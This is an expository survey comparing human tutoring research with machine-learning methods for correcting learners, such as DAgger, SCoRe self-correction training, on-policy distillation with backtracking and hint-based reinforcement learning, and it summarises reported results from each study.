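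When mistakes have no lasting effect, a learner may not need corrections. The passive program did well at Pong, one of the games Ostrovski and colleagues used. Pong has only three moves, and in many situations a wrong one makes no permanent difference.

None of these experiments varied how easily a learner could undo its mistakes while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of recoverability is still a guess based on theory and a few cases. Some mistakes clearly leave the expert nothing to do. For example, when the student submitted its patch before the expert's turn, Lauffer and colleagues had to throw the attempt away.

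## Can written corrections teach a model to fix its own errors?

In work by Lauffer and colleagues, an expert took over when a student's software repair was failing and fixed the student's mistakes, but a model working alone has to fix its own. Tutoring transcripts contain many mistakes and corrections, so a model trained on them might learn to correct mistakes in general, including its own.

Written corrections could teach a model three things. A model trained on the recorded lesson about 52 − 38, in which a pupil corrects 24 to 14, could learn the right answer and the method behind it. It could also learn the form of a correction, in which a wrong line is followed by a query and a better line. Or it could learn self-repair, which means noticing that something is wrong with a 24 it has just written and fixing it. A model that has learned only the form might write "wait, let me check" and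 then repeat the mistake.

### Two attempts at the same problem

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can correct its own answers. The model answers a question, then gets a message saying that its solution might contain an error and asking it to correct any it finds. The message is the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge whether a correction is needed. In one successful case, a model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

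Without further training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on its second attempt at problems than on its first, because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues tried to improve this by fine-tuning the model on recorded corrections of its own mistakes. In one method, the model attempted each problem twice, and the researchers kept the cases in which a wrong answer became right. In the other, they paired the model's wrong answers with correct answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table gives results on 500 competition mathematics problems, and its last two columns show shares of all problems.

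| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus cases with two right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
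| Reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections doesn't learn to leave right answers alone. Adding examples in which both the first answer and the revision were right taught it to do so, but it then fixed fewer mistakes, and in one case none.

### Why the records went out of date

The fine-tuned models often changed their first answers very little or not at all, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse". They also found a second problem, distribution shift, which is another name for covariate shift. As the model trained on the pairs, they tested how well it corrected both a fixed set of first answers it had written before training and new first answers it wrote at that point in training. It got better at correcting the old answers, even on problems outside the training set, but much worse at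 correcting the new ones.

The model had made the recorded mistakes itself, but training changed the model and therefore its mistakes. A pupil's recorded lesson can also be out of date by the time it arrives, because of the unstable bugs VanLehn described. The model's record, though, went out of date partly because the model studied it.

An experiment on computer programs points the same way. Training on pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as the 60.6% it reached with reinforcement learning. But when the model trained on pairs revised its own programs, its score fell by 1.8 points between the first attempt and the second, while the untrained model gained 3.0 points and the one trained by reinforcement learning gained 12.2. The model's own programs were for a different set of problems from the one used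 in training, which may explain some of the gap, but the model trained by reinforcement learning improved despite the same change of problems.

### Rewarding the second attempt

In SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method by Kumar and colleagues, the model makes both attempts itself throughout training, and a program checks the answers. Rewarding correct answers alone improved both attempts, but the second did not become more accurate than the first, because a model can get just as much reward on the training problems by giving its best answer first and not changing it.

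SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The model keeps making its usual mistakes and has to learn to improve on them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α set to 10, as in these experiments, fixing a wrong answer earns an extra 10 and spoiling a right one costs 10. Leaving an answer as it was earns no bonus. In mathematics, the gain from the first attempt to the second was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

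Most of SCoRe's improvement over the untrained model came from spoiling fewer right answers. On the 500 mathematics problems, the untrained model fixed 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, while SCoRe fixed 29 and spoiled 7. Training on pairs fixed 27 and spoiled 18. However, SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to fix, and in programming it fixed wrong answers on 15.2% of problems, compared with 4.3% for training on pairs.

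SCoRe also penalises bad corrections, whereas fine-tuning only gives the model good ones to copy. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of SCoRe's advantage came from using fresh mistakes. The experiment is still good evidence that these recorded corrections were not enough.

A later method, *ScRPO* (2025), also has the model practise on its own failures, but collects them in a pool first. The model then gets a failed solution back, reflects on what went wrong, and answers again. If the new answer is right, training reinforces the reflection but not the answer.

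### The same error in someone else's words

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it doesn't check its answer. To separate these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In one example, the model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user wrote it, but when its own answer began with the same statement, it stopped without correcting it.

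Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is in the model's answer) / (success when it is in the user's message).

Across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

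The blind spot probably comes from the text used for fine-tuning. Tsui counted expressions such as "wait" and "hold on" and found none in the typical example from five common datasets, compared with 170 in the typical example from a dataset written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning on just 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training, so the models must already have had much of the ability to correct themselves.

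Tsui's results seem much more hopeful than Kumar and colleagues', but the tests differ. Many of Tsui's errors were planted by a program or another model, and some were very easy to spot. When Tsui put real errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Written corrections can apparently get a model to act on errors it can recognise, but it may be unable to recognise many of the mistakes it naturally makes.

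### Predicting a correction without making one

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found a similar gap in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that is given a worked solution. They cut off some of the models' attempts just after an error and had the copy continue. A 4-billion-parameter copy recovered 88.5% of the time with the worked solution and 66% of the time without it.

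The copy could recover without finding the error, because it could use the solution to solve the problem again. Qiu and Agarwal asked copies of three sizes whether an attempt was correct so far. When given the solution, the copies flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty attempts, and two of the three flagged fewer errors than they did without it.

In a pilot experiment, Qiu and Agarwal then trained students on verified corrections. The students learned to predict these corrections but did not reliably make them when writing freely. No version of the training made them better at recovering from an error, and training on more corrections sometimes lowered their accuracy on other problems.

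A model can also pick up the language of correction without any sign that it fixes more errors. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" in the text student models wrote during on-policy distillation. The students used these words increasingly often, eventually more often than their teacher. The paper warns that this count measures a hesitant style, not successful corrections.

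The same paper concludes that distillation often works better on attempts the student wrote once, before training, than on fresh ones. A student's recorded attempts may therefore stay useful for longer than Kumar and colleagues' results suggest, at least when a teacher model scores every step and the aim is not specifically to teach self-correction.

### When other models' mistakes help

Training on corrections of other models' mistakes can make a model more accurate. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from several models, including LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 then identified the wrong step in each, explained the error and finished the solution correctly. They fine-tuned five models on ordinary worked solutions, both with and without these corrections. Some of the five were LLaMA-2 models, so a few of the errors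 may have been their own.

All five models did better with the corrections on all five tests, by between 0.3 and 4.6 points. To check whether extra training text explained the gains, An and colleagues also compared models trained on equal amounts of text. In that comparison, LLaMA-2-70B solved 83.5% of school mathematics problems with corrections and 82.1% without, a difference of about 18 problems out of 1,319. A smaller model gained 1.5 points. Each score is the best of 20 saved versions of a model, so differences of this size warrant some caution.

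The models had one attempt at each problem and didn't correct their answers, so the tests measured accuracy, not self-repair. The corrections may have helped models avoid mistakes. Models trained with corrections assigned lower probabilities to wrong solutions, relative to right ones, than models trained without them.

Explanations mattered, as they do when human students study erroneous examples. LLaMA-2-70B's score dropped when An and colleagues removed the explanations or the corrected solutions, but not identifying the wrong step made less difference.

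They also found that GPT-4 could correct 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's mistakes on competition problems but only 8% of its own. The comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4's own mistakes tended to be on harder problems.

### Mistakes in the pretraining text

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced mistakes much earlier, during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used program-generated mathematics problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from a chain of other quantities. Models most often make mistakes on these problems by starting to calculate a quantity before they have the numbers it depends on. The program inserted these false starts into correct solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back".

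Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the text with mistakes covered fewer problems. Models trained on it still did better, and more mistakes generally helped more. When the program inserted false starts at a rate of 50%, accuracy on one of the hardest sets of problems rose from 78% to 94%. The models rarely copied the mistakes. Those trained with a rate of 20% retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

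A program generated these errors by imitating one that the models really make. DART similarly models its disturbances on a robot's errors. The imitation can be crude. Ye and colleagues also created false starts by taking a later step from the correct solution and inserting it too early, even though some of these steps weren't wrong. The table gives the average accuracy over all their tests; models trained on flawless solutions scored 91.8%.

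| Rate of inserted mistakes | Real errors | Later steps inserted too early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

Ye and colleagues also studied detecting errors separately from correcting them. In a model trained only on correct solutions, they could usually tell from its internal activity whether the next quantity was ready to calculate. This signal revealed about 60% of the model's mistakes as it made them. But having the model retry whenever the signal indicated a mistake raised accuracy on a hard set of problems only from 78% to 80%. The model's internal activity contained some information about its mistakes, but the model was not good at finding a different way to continue.

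Adding the corrections later worked less well. The researchers took models pretrained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned them on solutions with mistakes, at a rate of 20%, and their corrections. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters brought the average to 92.9% at best. Adjusting all the parameters brought it to 96.9%, but took as much text as pretraining.

Tsui used the same kind of light fine-tuning and got a large effect. Perhaps Tsui's models had already been trained on corrections in ordinary web text, while Ye and colleagues' models had not been trained on any. If so, light fine-tuning might bring out a model's existing ability to correct errors but be unable to create that ability.

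Ye and colleagues scored final answers, and a model could retract its own steps before reaching one. Their results therefore include some self-repair, but they don't show how much of the gain came from repairing mistakes rather than avoiding them.

### Conversations without mistakes

Tutoring transcripts might also help simply because they are conversations. In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) used a LLaMA 3 model to rewrite mathematical web pages as conversations in seven styles. They then continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on each style separately, using the same amount of text each time.

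| Training text | School mathematics | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 13.0% | 29.2% |
| Rephrased web pages | 11.7% | 29.2% |
| Two professors | 13.5% | 29.1% |
| Expert and layperson | 17.7% | 31.7% |
| Interview | 20.9% | 32.1% |
| Two students | 21.3% | 32.7% |
| Teacher and student | 22.7% | 32.9% |
| Debate | 24.0% | 33.1% |
| Joint problem-solving | 24.7% | 33.4% |

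Conversations between a teacher and a student were much better training text than the original pages, but debates and joint problem-solving were slightly better. Akter and colleagues think a gap in knowledge between the speakers leads to fuller explanations, whereas two professors can take a lot for granted. But the size of the gap doesn't predict the mathematics scores. Conversations with a layperson, who knows least, helped less than every other style except conversations between two professors. Akter and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits more from speakers working out a problem together.

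The instructions for the teacher-student style asked for a student with questions and a teacher who answers them step by step, but did not ask for mistakes. The gains, which Akter and colleagues measured only as accuracy, are therefore evidence for questions and explanations rather than corrections. Some of the gains could also come from knowledge that the LLaMA model added as it rewrote the pages. But a much smaller version produced joint problem-solving text that was nearly as useful, with a score of 22.4% in school mathematics.

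### A missing comparison

| Study | Whose errors the models trained on | Main comparison | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | The model's own, recorded before training | Reinforcement learning on its current attempts | Self-repair |
| An and colleagues | Mostly other models' | The same amount of text without corrections | Accuracy |
| Ye and colleagues | A program's | The same amount of text without errors | Accuracy, with retractions allowed |
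| Akter and colleagues | None requested | Web pages and other styles of conversation | Accuracy |

None of these studies trains one copy of a model on corrections of its own errors and another copy on the same number of corrections of others' errors. Research on language models seems to lack this comparison, so we can't say how much a model loses by training on corrections of others' errors instead of its own.

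*CroCo* (2026) made a similar comparison for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Tuning EuroLLM-9B on its own answers gave wins in 10 of 14 settings. When the answers came from another model, aya-3B, and everything else stayed the same, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. This suggests that a model's own text can be especially useful to it, but the pairs did not include corrections.

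An and colleagues' method would suit the missing experiment well, since LLaMA-2-70B was both a learner and a source of errors. Researchers could train one copy of LLaMA-2-70B on GPT-4's corrections of that model's errors, and another on the same number of GPT-4's corrections of GPT-3.5's errors on the same questions. They would then need to test how well each copy corrects its own new mistakes.

### What a tutoring transcript can supply

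Tutoring transcripts can supply correct methods, explanations of common errors and many examples of corrections. There is fairly good evidence that such text improves a model's accuracy, but much weaker evidence that it teaches self-repair. Transcripts have a particular disadvantage for self-repair because it is usually the tutor who notices the student's mistake. A model that learns to continue such a conversation therefore learns to correct someone else, which Tsui's models could already do much better than correct themselves.

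Developers could rewrite the transcripts so that the pupil who wrote 24 stops, sees that the 5 should now be a 4, and changes it. The transcripts would then be closer to Ye and colleagues' solutions, in which the same writer makes each mistake and retracts it. These studies did not try this with real tutoring, and the model would still be trained on pupils' mistakes rather than its own.

A model can also use recorded mistakes for practice. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues gave the model first attempts saved from before its training, had it write corrections, and rewarded the ones that worked. They found that this could help considerably when training data were limited. Pupils' mistakes could be used in the same way if a program can check the answers. Leaving out the tutor's reply would make the model find the correction itself.

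## Can the tutor do the job?

On-policy correction depends on a tutor who can respond well to whatever the learner has just done, and most arguments for it assume that such a tutor is available. Human tutors and teacher models both have trouble responding this well, and some of their difficulties are similar.

### A simple rule that tutors break

The contingent shift rule is simple to state, but the tutors in the 1978 experiment and its replication followed it only about 70% of the time. The reading teachers in Rodgers and D'Agostino's study followed it even less often. A tutor can break the rule by changing the level of help in the wrong direction or by not changing it.

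Wood calls contingent tutoring an ideal that is "almost impossible to achieve in practice". The tutor has to remember how much help they gave last time and whether it worked, while watching the learner and deciding what to do next. When a hint fails, tutors often repeat it with more detail instead of pointing or preparing the next step, and the added detail makes the hint harder to follow.

Tutors also have to hold back. Wood borrows the philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that asking someone to do something creates an urge to do it oneself if they don't. A tutor who has asked for the next biggest blocks has to sit still while the child picks up the wrong ones. Wood thinks this constant restraint is one reason teachers of young children are worn out by the end of the day.

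Knowing a task well does not guarantee that someone can tutor it. Some of the six-year-olds in the shopping game could count on from a 10-pence coin but could not help a partner who couldn't. Wood designed the pyramid and, with Heather Wood, tried it with more than 600 children, but the children still found solutions that neither researcher had foreseen, such as building from the corners outwards.

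### What tutors think their pupils know

To choose what to help with, a tutor has to work out what the learner has misunderstood. *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) tested how well tutors do this. Eleven undergraduates in biology or nursing each taught two eighth-graders about blood circulation. Twice in each session, the pupil drew the path of blood through the body, and the tutor drew what they thought the pupil believed. Equipment failures left data from 15 pairs.

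The tutors noticed 63% of the correct facts that pupils were missing, but only 7% of the pupils' incorrect ideas. They recognised when a pupil had the most accurate overall picture of the circulation 82% of the time, but identified other pictures, such as a single loop, 15% of the time. Overall, they were right in 53% of cases. It follows that about 57% of the pupils' drawings showed the most accurate picture, so a tutor who always assumed that the pupil had that picture would have been right slightly more often than the real tutors.

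Jeong and colleagues conclude that the tutors assumed pupils knew what they had been told. The tutors did a little better with their second pupil, when they could only ask general questions that prompted the pupil to explain. They noticed 13% of incorrect ideas, compared with none in the ordinary sessions. Perhaps tutors learn more about a pupil when they talk less, but these tutors had also had some practice by then, and only five of the ordinary sessions produced usable data.

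These tutors were beginners, but experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 biology teachers, with an average of 13 years' teaching experience, with 25 biology students. Each tutored one seventh-grader on the same topic. The researchers scored the pupils' drawings from 0 to 11, with 10 or more for a correct picture, and scored the tutors' guesses the same way.

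| | Pupils' actual score | Teachers' and students' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through the session | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| At the end | 7.9 | 10.1 |

By the end, the average tutor believed that the pupil had a correct picture. The teachers were not reliably more accurate than the students at either point. The students' overestimates grew during the session from about 1.0 to 2.3 points, while the teachers' stayed at about 2. But the teachers had a better idea of how far to trust their own judgment. More confident teachers tended to be more accurate, while the students' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

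Herppich and colleagues report that Chi, Siler and Jeong also found in 2004 that student tutors overestimate what pupils understand correctly and underestimate what they get wrong. They attributed this to tutors starting from their own correct understanding. A tutor who knows that blood passes through the lungs may hear a vague answer and fill in the rest.

Asking pupils directly whether they understand is not much use either. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students taught research methods to undergraduates. The quality of the undergraduates' answers was the best guide to what they knew. Their questions were a poor guide, and their replies to "Do you understand?" were very misleading. So after a pupil has watched borrowing demonstrated in 52 − 38, a tutor would learn more by setting 61 − 27 than by asking whether it made sense.

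These findings may help explain why tailored help so often adds little in experiments on human learning. If tutors miss most of a pupil's wrong ideas, much of their help isn't tailored to those ideas. A tutor who could see the wrong ideas might achieve more. They should be easier to see in written subtraction, where a wrong answer such as 26 often reveals the bug, than in lessons about the heart, where a pupil can hold a wrong idea for an hour without writing it down.

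### How long to let a learner struggle

When Wood and Wood began to write tutoring programs, they needed a definite rule for how long to wait before helping a child. Wood came to doubt that anyone could set one in advance, because the right moment depends on the subject, what the child knows and what the child is trying to do. QUADRATIC therefore let pupils decide when to get help.

John Anderson, who pioneered computer tutoring at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that pupils might use hints to avoid work. But pupils using QUADRATIC took longer, on average, before asking for help than before making a right or wrong move. Wood infers that they were thinking about the problem first. More than 90% of them made their wrong moves faster than their right ones. A quick tutor may therefore interrupt a pupil who is about to ask for help or correct a mistake. Wood advises tutors to check whether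 they leave enough time for pupils to do either.

Letting pupils decide when to get help also has a drawback, because the weaker ones seldom asked for it after an error. The human tutor has to guess when to interrupt, while the program relies on pupils to ask, and they may not realise that they need help.

### Labelling a robot's mistakes

Unlike a tutor at a table, a person who teaches a robot by DAgger usually watches the robot's attempt and afterwards states what it should have done at each point. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared this with ordinary demonstrations, in which the person steers the robot through the task.

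The first experiments used a simulated expert that always knew the best move. In 100 small grid worlds, a robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares, while random slips sometimes sent it the wrong way. When the robot's policy was a simple linear model that couldn't copy the expert exactly, it learned better from expert labels on the situations it had reached itself than from expert demonstrations. When its policy was a large decision tree that could copy the expert, the two methods did equally well. They also did about equally well when many of the expert's labels were random, although both then needed more data. These results agree with the theory that live correction matters most when the learner can't match the expert.

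Ten people then used both methods to teach a real robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. After 60 attempts or demonstrations, the robot succeeded 60% of the time when people had demonstrated the task and 40% when they had labelled its attempts. The difference was statistically significant, though this was a small pilot study.

Laskey and colleagues found that people's labels were often inconsistent. Someone steering a robot sees at once what each movement does and can adjust the next one, whereas someone labelling a recording has to imagine what would have happened. Like a teacher marking homework, the labeller also can't do what a tutor does and check from the learner's next action whether the help worked.

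The robot's mistakes also created harder problems for both the person and the robot. A good demonstration consists mostly of pushing forwards and sideways. After a bad push, the robot may need a complicated manoeuvre to recover, which the person has to work out and the robot has to learn, even though a competent robot would rarely need it. Laskey and colleagues proved that in some cases a learner is certain to reach the best policy from enough demonstrations but may settle on a worse one if it trains on the situations its own actions lead to. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner only with the best policy for the situations it collected, and even that policy may be poor if those situations are hard enough.

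### When a student's text misleads its teacher

A teacher model can give feedback on every word a student model writes, but it may have been trained on little text like the student's. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite mismatches. Ordinary exposure bias affects students that train on their teacher's solutions. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to judge what should come next in student text that may contain errors the teacher would never make. The paper calls this second mismatch "reversed exposure bias".

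Their measurements suggest, but don't establish, that the teacher's predictions are less reliable in the student's text than in its own. The teacher gave the student's words lower probabilities than the student did, but any teacher that detected a mistake would do the same. The gap between the teacher's predictions in the two texts also widened as the texts grew longer. Some of this would happen even if its predictions were fully reliable in both, because the content of the texts diverges too.

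Their remedy is to let the student make small mistakes, then return to the point where it began to go wrong. It works as follows:

1. The student writes a solution step by step.
2. After each step, the teacher model's probabilities for the words in that step are combined into a score, V, which is their geometric mean. If a step has three words with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, V is the cube root of 0.04, or about 0.34.
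3. The student continues as long as V stays above a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher is itself unsure what should come next, since there may be several good ways to continue.
4. When V falls below the threshold, the algorithm looks back for the step with the steepest drop in V, provided that the step before it was still acceptable.
5. The teacher writes a new continuation from just before that step.
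6. The student trains on its own text up to the point where it was stopped, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's continuation.

Suppose the student is working on 52 − 38, and the threshold is 0.3 throughout:

| Student's step | V |
|---|---|
| 2 is less than 8, so borrow ten | 0.90 |
| 12 − 8 = 4 | 0.85 |
| 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.40 |
| The answer is 24 | 0.25 |

The score falls below the threshold at the last step, but it drops most steeply at the third, where the student did not reduce the 5. The teacher therefore continues from the second step and does not build on the mistake. The student's training text still includes the mistake, followed by the correction.

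In the main tests, a student model with 4 billion parameters learned from one of two larger teacher models. Each score below is the average of eleven results on mathematics problems. In some of those results, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is right.

| Training text | Teacher with 32 billion parameters | Teacher with 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solutions | 52.8% | 68.3% |
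| Student's solutions, with the teacher replacing unlikely steps at once (best setting) | 59.4% | 75.1% |
| Student's solutions with backtracking | 66.6% | 77.6% |

When the teacher had to continue directly from the faulty step, accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 85.6% to 82.8%. This is better evidence that faulty text harms the teacher's help, although the drop is only 14 problems. Leaving the student's faulty steps out of the training text lowered accuracy to 83.6%, so the student seems to have benefited from seeing its own mistakes as well. These tests measured correct answers, not how often the student repaired an error.

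The threshold determines when the tutor steps in, which was Wood's question. Wang and colleagues tried several values and got the best results with a moderate one. A low threshold let serious errors through, and a high one kept interrupting acceptable work.

It is less clear how much the second mismatch matters in practice. In a test with smaller models, backtracking did about as well as a recent version of on-policy distillation. The two scored 79.0% and 79.2% on the competition problems, and backtracking was about one point ahead on two harder tests. A teacher that comments on the student's text without backtracking can evidently still be good, although Wang and colleagues point out that backtracking needs less memory and time.

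### Attempts too poor to correct

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* that students can do better if they ignore some of the teacher's comments. In on-policy distillation, a common score for a word is log(q/p), where p is the student's probability for the word and q is the teacher's. If the student gives a word 50% and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is −0.22. If the teacher instead gives it one chance in a million, the score is −13.1, so this one word has as much influence as about 59 words like the first. They argue that such extreme values are often unreliable and can make training collapse.

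A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.8% on three mathematics competitions after ordinary on-policy distillation. Discarding the most extreme comments raised the average to 47.7%, and the team's full method raised it to 49.9%. The full method uses the usual measure where student and teacher roughly agree. Elsewhere, it trains the student towards the words the teacher rates most likely, because a teacher that rates the student's word very unlikely may still provide a better one.

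Better comments can't help if a weak student's attempts at hard problems contain little worth commenting on. Xing and colleagues also address this problem by having the teacher write the opening and the student continue, much as Li and colleagues had the teacher take most of the early turns in software repair.

Wood noticed the same difficulty in children. A child who is unsure about too many things at once can get plenty of feedback without being able to tell what it refers to. Human tutors usually respond by setting an easier problem, so the child still does the work. A teacher model that writes the opening also makes the problem easier, but by doing part of it.

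### Help that responds to failure

People who label recordings of a robot can't share control during the attempt. In other versions of DAgger, the expert usually hands over control on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the learner is doing. In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention a similar method for language models. It gives the student the opening of a correct solution and shortens that opening on a fixed schedule, so a student that was falling behind would lose the help as fast as one that was doing well.

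Some recent methods do respond to the learner. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), a robot asks for help when its uncertainty about its next action exceeds a threshold. It shows the teacher what it plans to do. The teacher can approve the plan, or reject it and demonstrate the right action. The robot adjusts the threshold based on how uncertain it was when its past plans were good and when they were bad.

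The user chooses a goal for the threshold, such as having the robot ask for help before 90% of its failures. If the robot had been only slightly uncertain before many of its recent failures, the threshold would have to come down, and the robot would ask more often. The robot also sometimes asks at random, which can reveal mistakes it makes while confident. QUADRATIC had no such safeguard for weak pupils who seldom asked for help.

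The teacher's third option is to relabel a failure. If the robot was told to pick up the red block and plans to pick up the blue one, the teacher can save the plan as a correct example of picking up the blue block. This is a little like Wood's advice to follow a learner who does something sensible but unexpected. Luijkx and colleagues report that using the robot's own plans in these ways reduces the number of demonstrations it needs. The method suits infrequent decisions, such as where to grasp an object, because nobody could approve a plan several times a second.

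*Scaf-GRPO* comes closer to Wood's ladder. It adds hints to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in which a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. The model gets no hints for roughly the first 15% of training, because many problems that defeat it at first soon become solvable with practice. After that, whenever all its attempts at a problem fail, it gets hints of three kinds, in order, until it succeeds:

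| Kind of hint | What it gives | Possible hint for 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The concept or formula needed | "This needs borrowing" |
| Planning | An outline of the solution | "Borrow for the units, then adjust the tens" |
| Solution | A concrete step of the calculation | "12 − 8 = 4" |

The successful attempt then replaces one of the failures. With one success in a group of eight, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success now scores 2.65 and each failure scores −0.38, whereas before they all scored zero. The model can learn from the problem again, using a solution it wrote itself.

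All five models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better with hints than with GRPO alone, by an average of 2.7 to 5.7 points across seven mathematics tests. The largest gain was for a 7-billion-parameter model, which rose from 45.2% to 50.9%. The same model reached 46.6% with LUFFY, a method that mixes complete expert solutions with the model's own attempts, which is some evidence that a hint can be better than a full demonstration. But comparing hints with plain GRPO can't show whether the grading of the hints mattered, since any hint that led to a success would have given the model something to learn from.

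The hints also ignore what the model got wrong. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote them in advance from the correct solutions, so a student that answered 26 and one that answered 24 would get the same hints in the same order. The four methods adapt different things:

| Method | When the teacher helps | Amount of help | Does the help address the learner's own attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | In every situation the learner reaches | Always the full correct action | Yes |
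| Backtracking | When the student's step becomes too unlikely | The rest of the solution | Yes |
| *ASKDAGGER* | When the robot is uncertain, and sometimes at random | Approval, or a demonstration if the plan is wrong | Yes |
| *Scaf-GRPO* | When every attempt fails | The least that leads to a success | No |

*Scaf-GRPO* is the closest of these to the contingent shift rule. Under that rule, a tutor who has just succeeded with a level 3 hint starts the next step a little lower. *Scaf-GRPO* instead starts every problem with no help and works up through the hint levels. This takes little computation, but a child taught this way might give up before the tutor reached a useful hint.

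### Teaching a small model to converse

Two projects have modelled their teaching on the way adults talk to small children. In the earlier one, described by Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Ma and colleagues (2024) taught words to a student language model by "trial and demonstration", combining the student's own attempts with examples from a teacher model. They found that the student benefited from the teacher's choices.

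Salhan and colleagues took on the harder task of teaching a small model to hold a conversation. In naming their system ContingentChat, they use "contingency" more broadly than Wood does, to mean prompt and meaningful replies to what the other person has said. The student model had 125 million parameters and had trained on 100 million words, an amount meant to be plausible for a child. It could write grammatical sentences but replied poorly in conversation. For example, when asked what it liked to do in summer, it began its answer with "What's the matter?"

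In the first experiment, the student read part of a telephone conversation and wrote the next turn. A much larger teacher model rewrote that turn to make it more coherent, and the student trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own. The correction was on-policy because each rewrite started from something the student had just written. After five rounds on different conversations, the best version's average score on a set of language tests rose from 28.5 to 30.9, and its cohesion score rose from 0.43 to 0.50. But a version set up to handle longer passages scored only 27.3 on the language tests. People who read the best version's conversations judged them grammatical and cohesive, but not appropriate or coherent.

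In the second experiment, a different teacher model wrote replies at a chosen level of difficulty, using the scale that language schools use for foreign learners. The level rose from elementary to near-native over five rounds, to try to keep the replies just beyond what the student could manage. In a separate run, the level fell instead.

After five rounds, the student averaged 30.7 on the language tests in both runs, slightly below the best result with the first teacher, though the change of teacher makes that comparison uncertain. The two runs used the same teacher, and making the language steadily harder was no better on these tests than making it steadily easier. Neither run tested what a responsive parent might do, because the level changed after each round whether or not the student had coped with the last one. The expert's share in DAgger changes in the same way.
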